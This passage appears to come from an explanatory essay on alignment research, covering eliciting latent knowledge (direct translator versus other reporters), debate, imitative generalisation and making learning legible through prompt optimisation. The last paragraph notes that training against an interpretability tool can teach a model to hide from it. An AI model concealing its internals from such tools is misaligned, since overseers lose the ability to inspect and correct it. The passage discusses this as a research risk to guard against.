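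Christiano and colleagues leave open whether people would be stuck. They compare the situation to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our whole world, along with a program that turns the simulation into video. Working out the code from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding ourselves in it might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once someone saw it. This hope didn't satisfy them because they couldn't say how anyone would recognise the right match in general. They spend much of their report looking for ways to make training favour the direct translator even when both reporters fit the data.

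The counterexamples show that neither method is guaranteed to work, even under generous assumptions. They don't show how often real networks would fail in these ways. Irving took a similar view in a comment on the 2022 notes. He thought safety might depend on whether judgements about small groups of claims are accurate enough to fall within a safety margin. Otherwise, researchers would need to solve something like the vault problem and restrict a model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

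### Readable learning

The idea of storing what a model learns in readable form has come up again in work on prompt optimisation. The 2026 post on Biddulph and Carroll's *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* calls this legible learning and suggests that it could extend from prompts to scaffolds, programs that prompt a language model one or more times to complete a task. One commenter saw big similarities to imitative generalisation. A developer can read a short system prompt without needing debate to interpret it, but might need debate for a large scaffold.

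Another suggestion in the comments addresses skills that a prompt leaves out. Developers would train a small set of extra weights to capture the difference between a model trained by reinforcement learning and one that follows the optimised prompt. They would then use interpretability tools to find clues about what those weights do, and could add the missing knowledge to the prompt and repeat. Training against an interpretability tool usually risks teaching a model to hide from it. Here the reward would go to prompts that describe the missing behaviour accurately, so training would favour using the tool well. Each round would move more of what the network learned into text, which is close to what Christiano wanted from Z, but anything that nobody can yet describe would stay in the weights.
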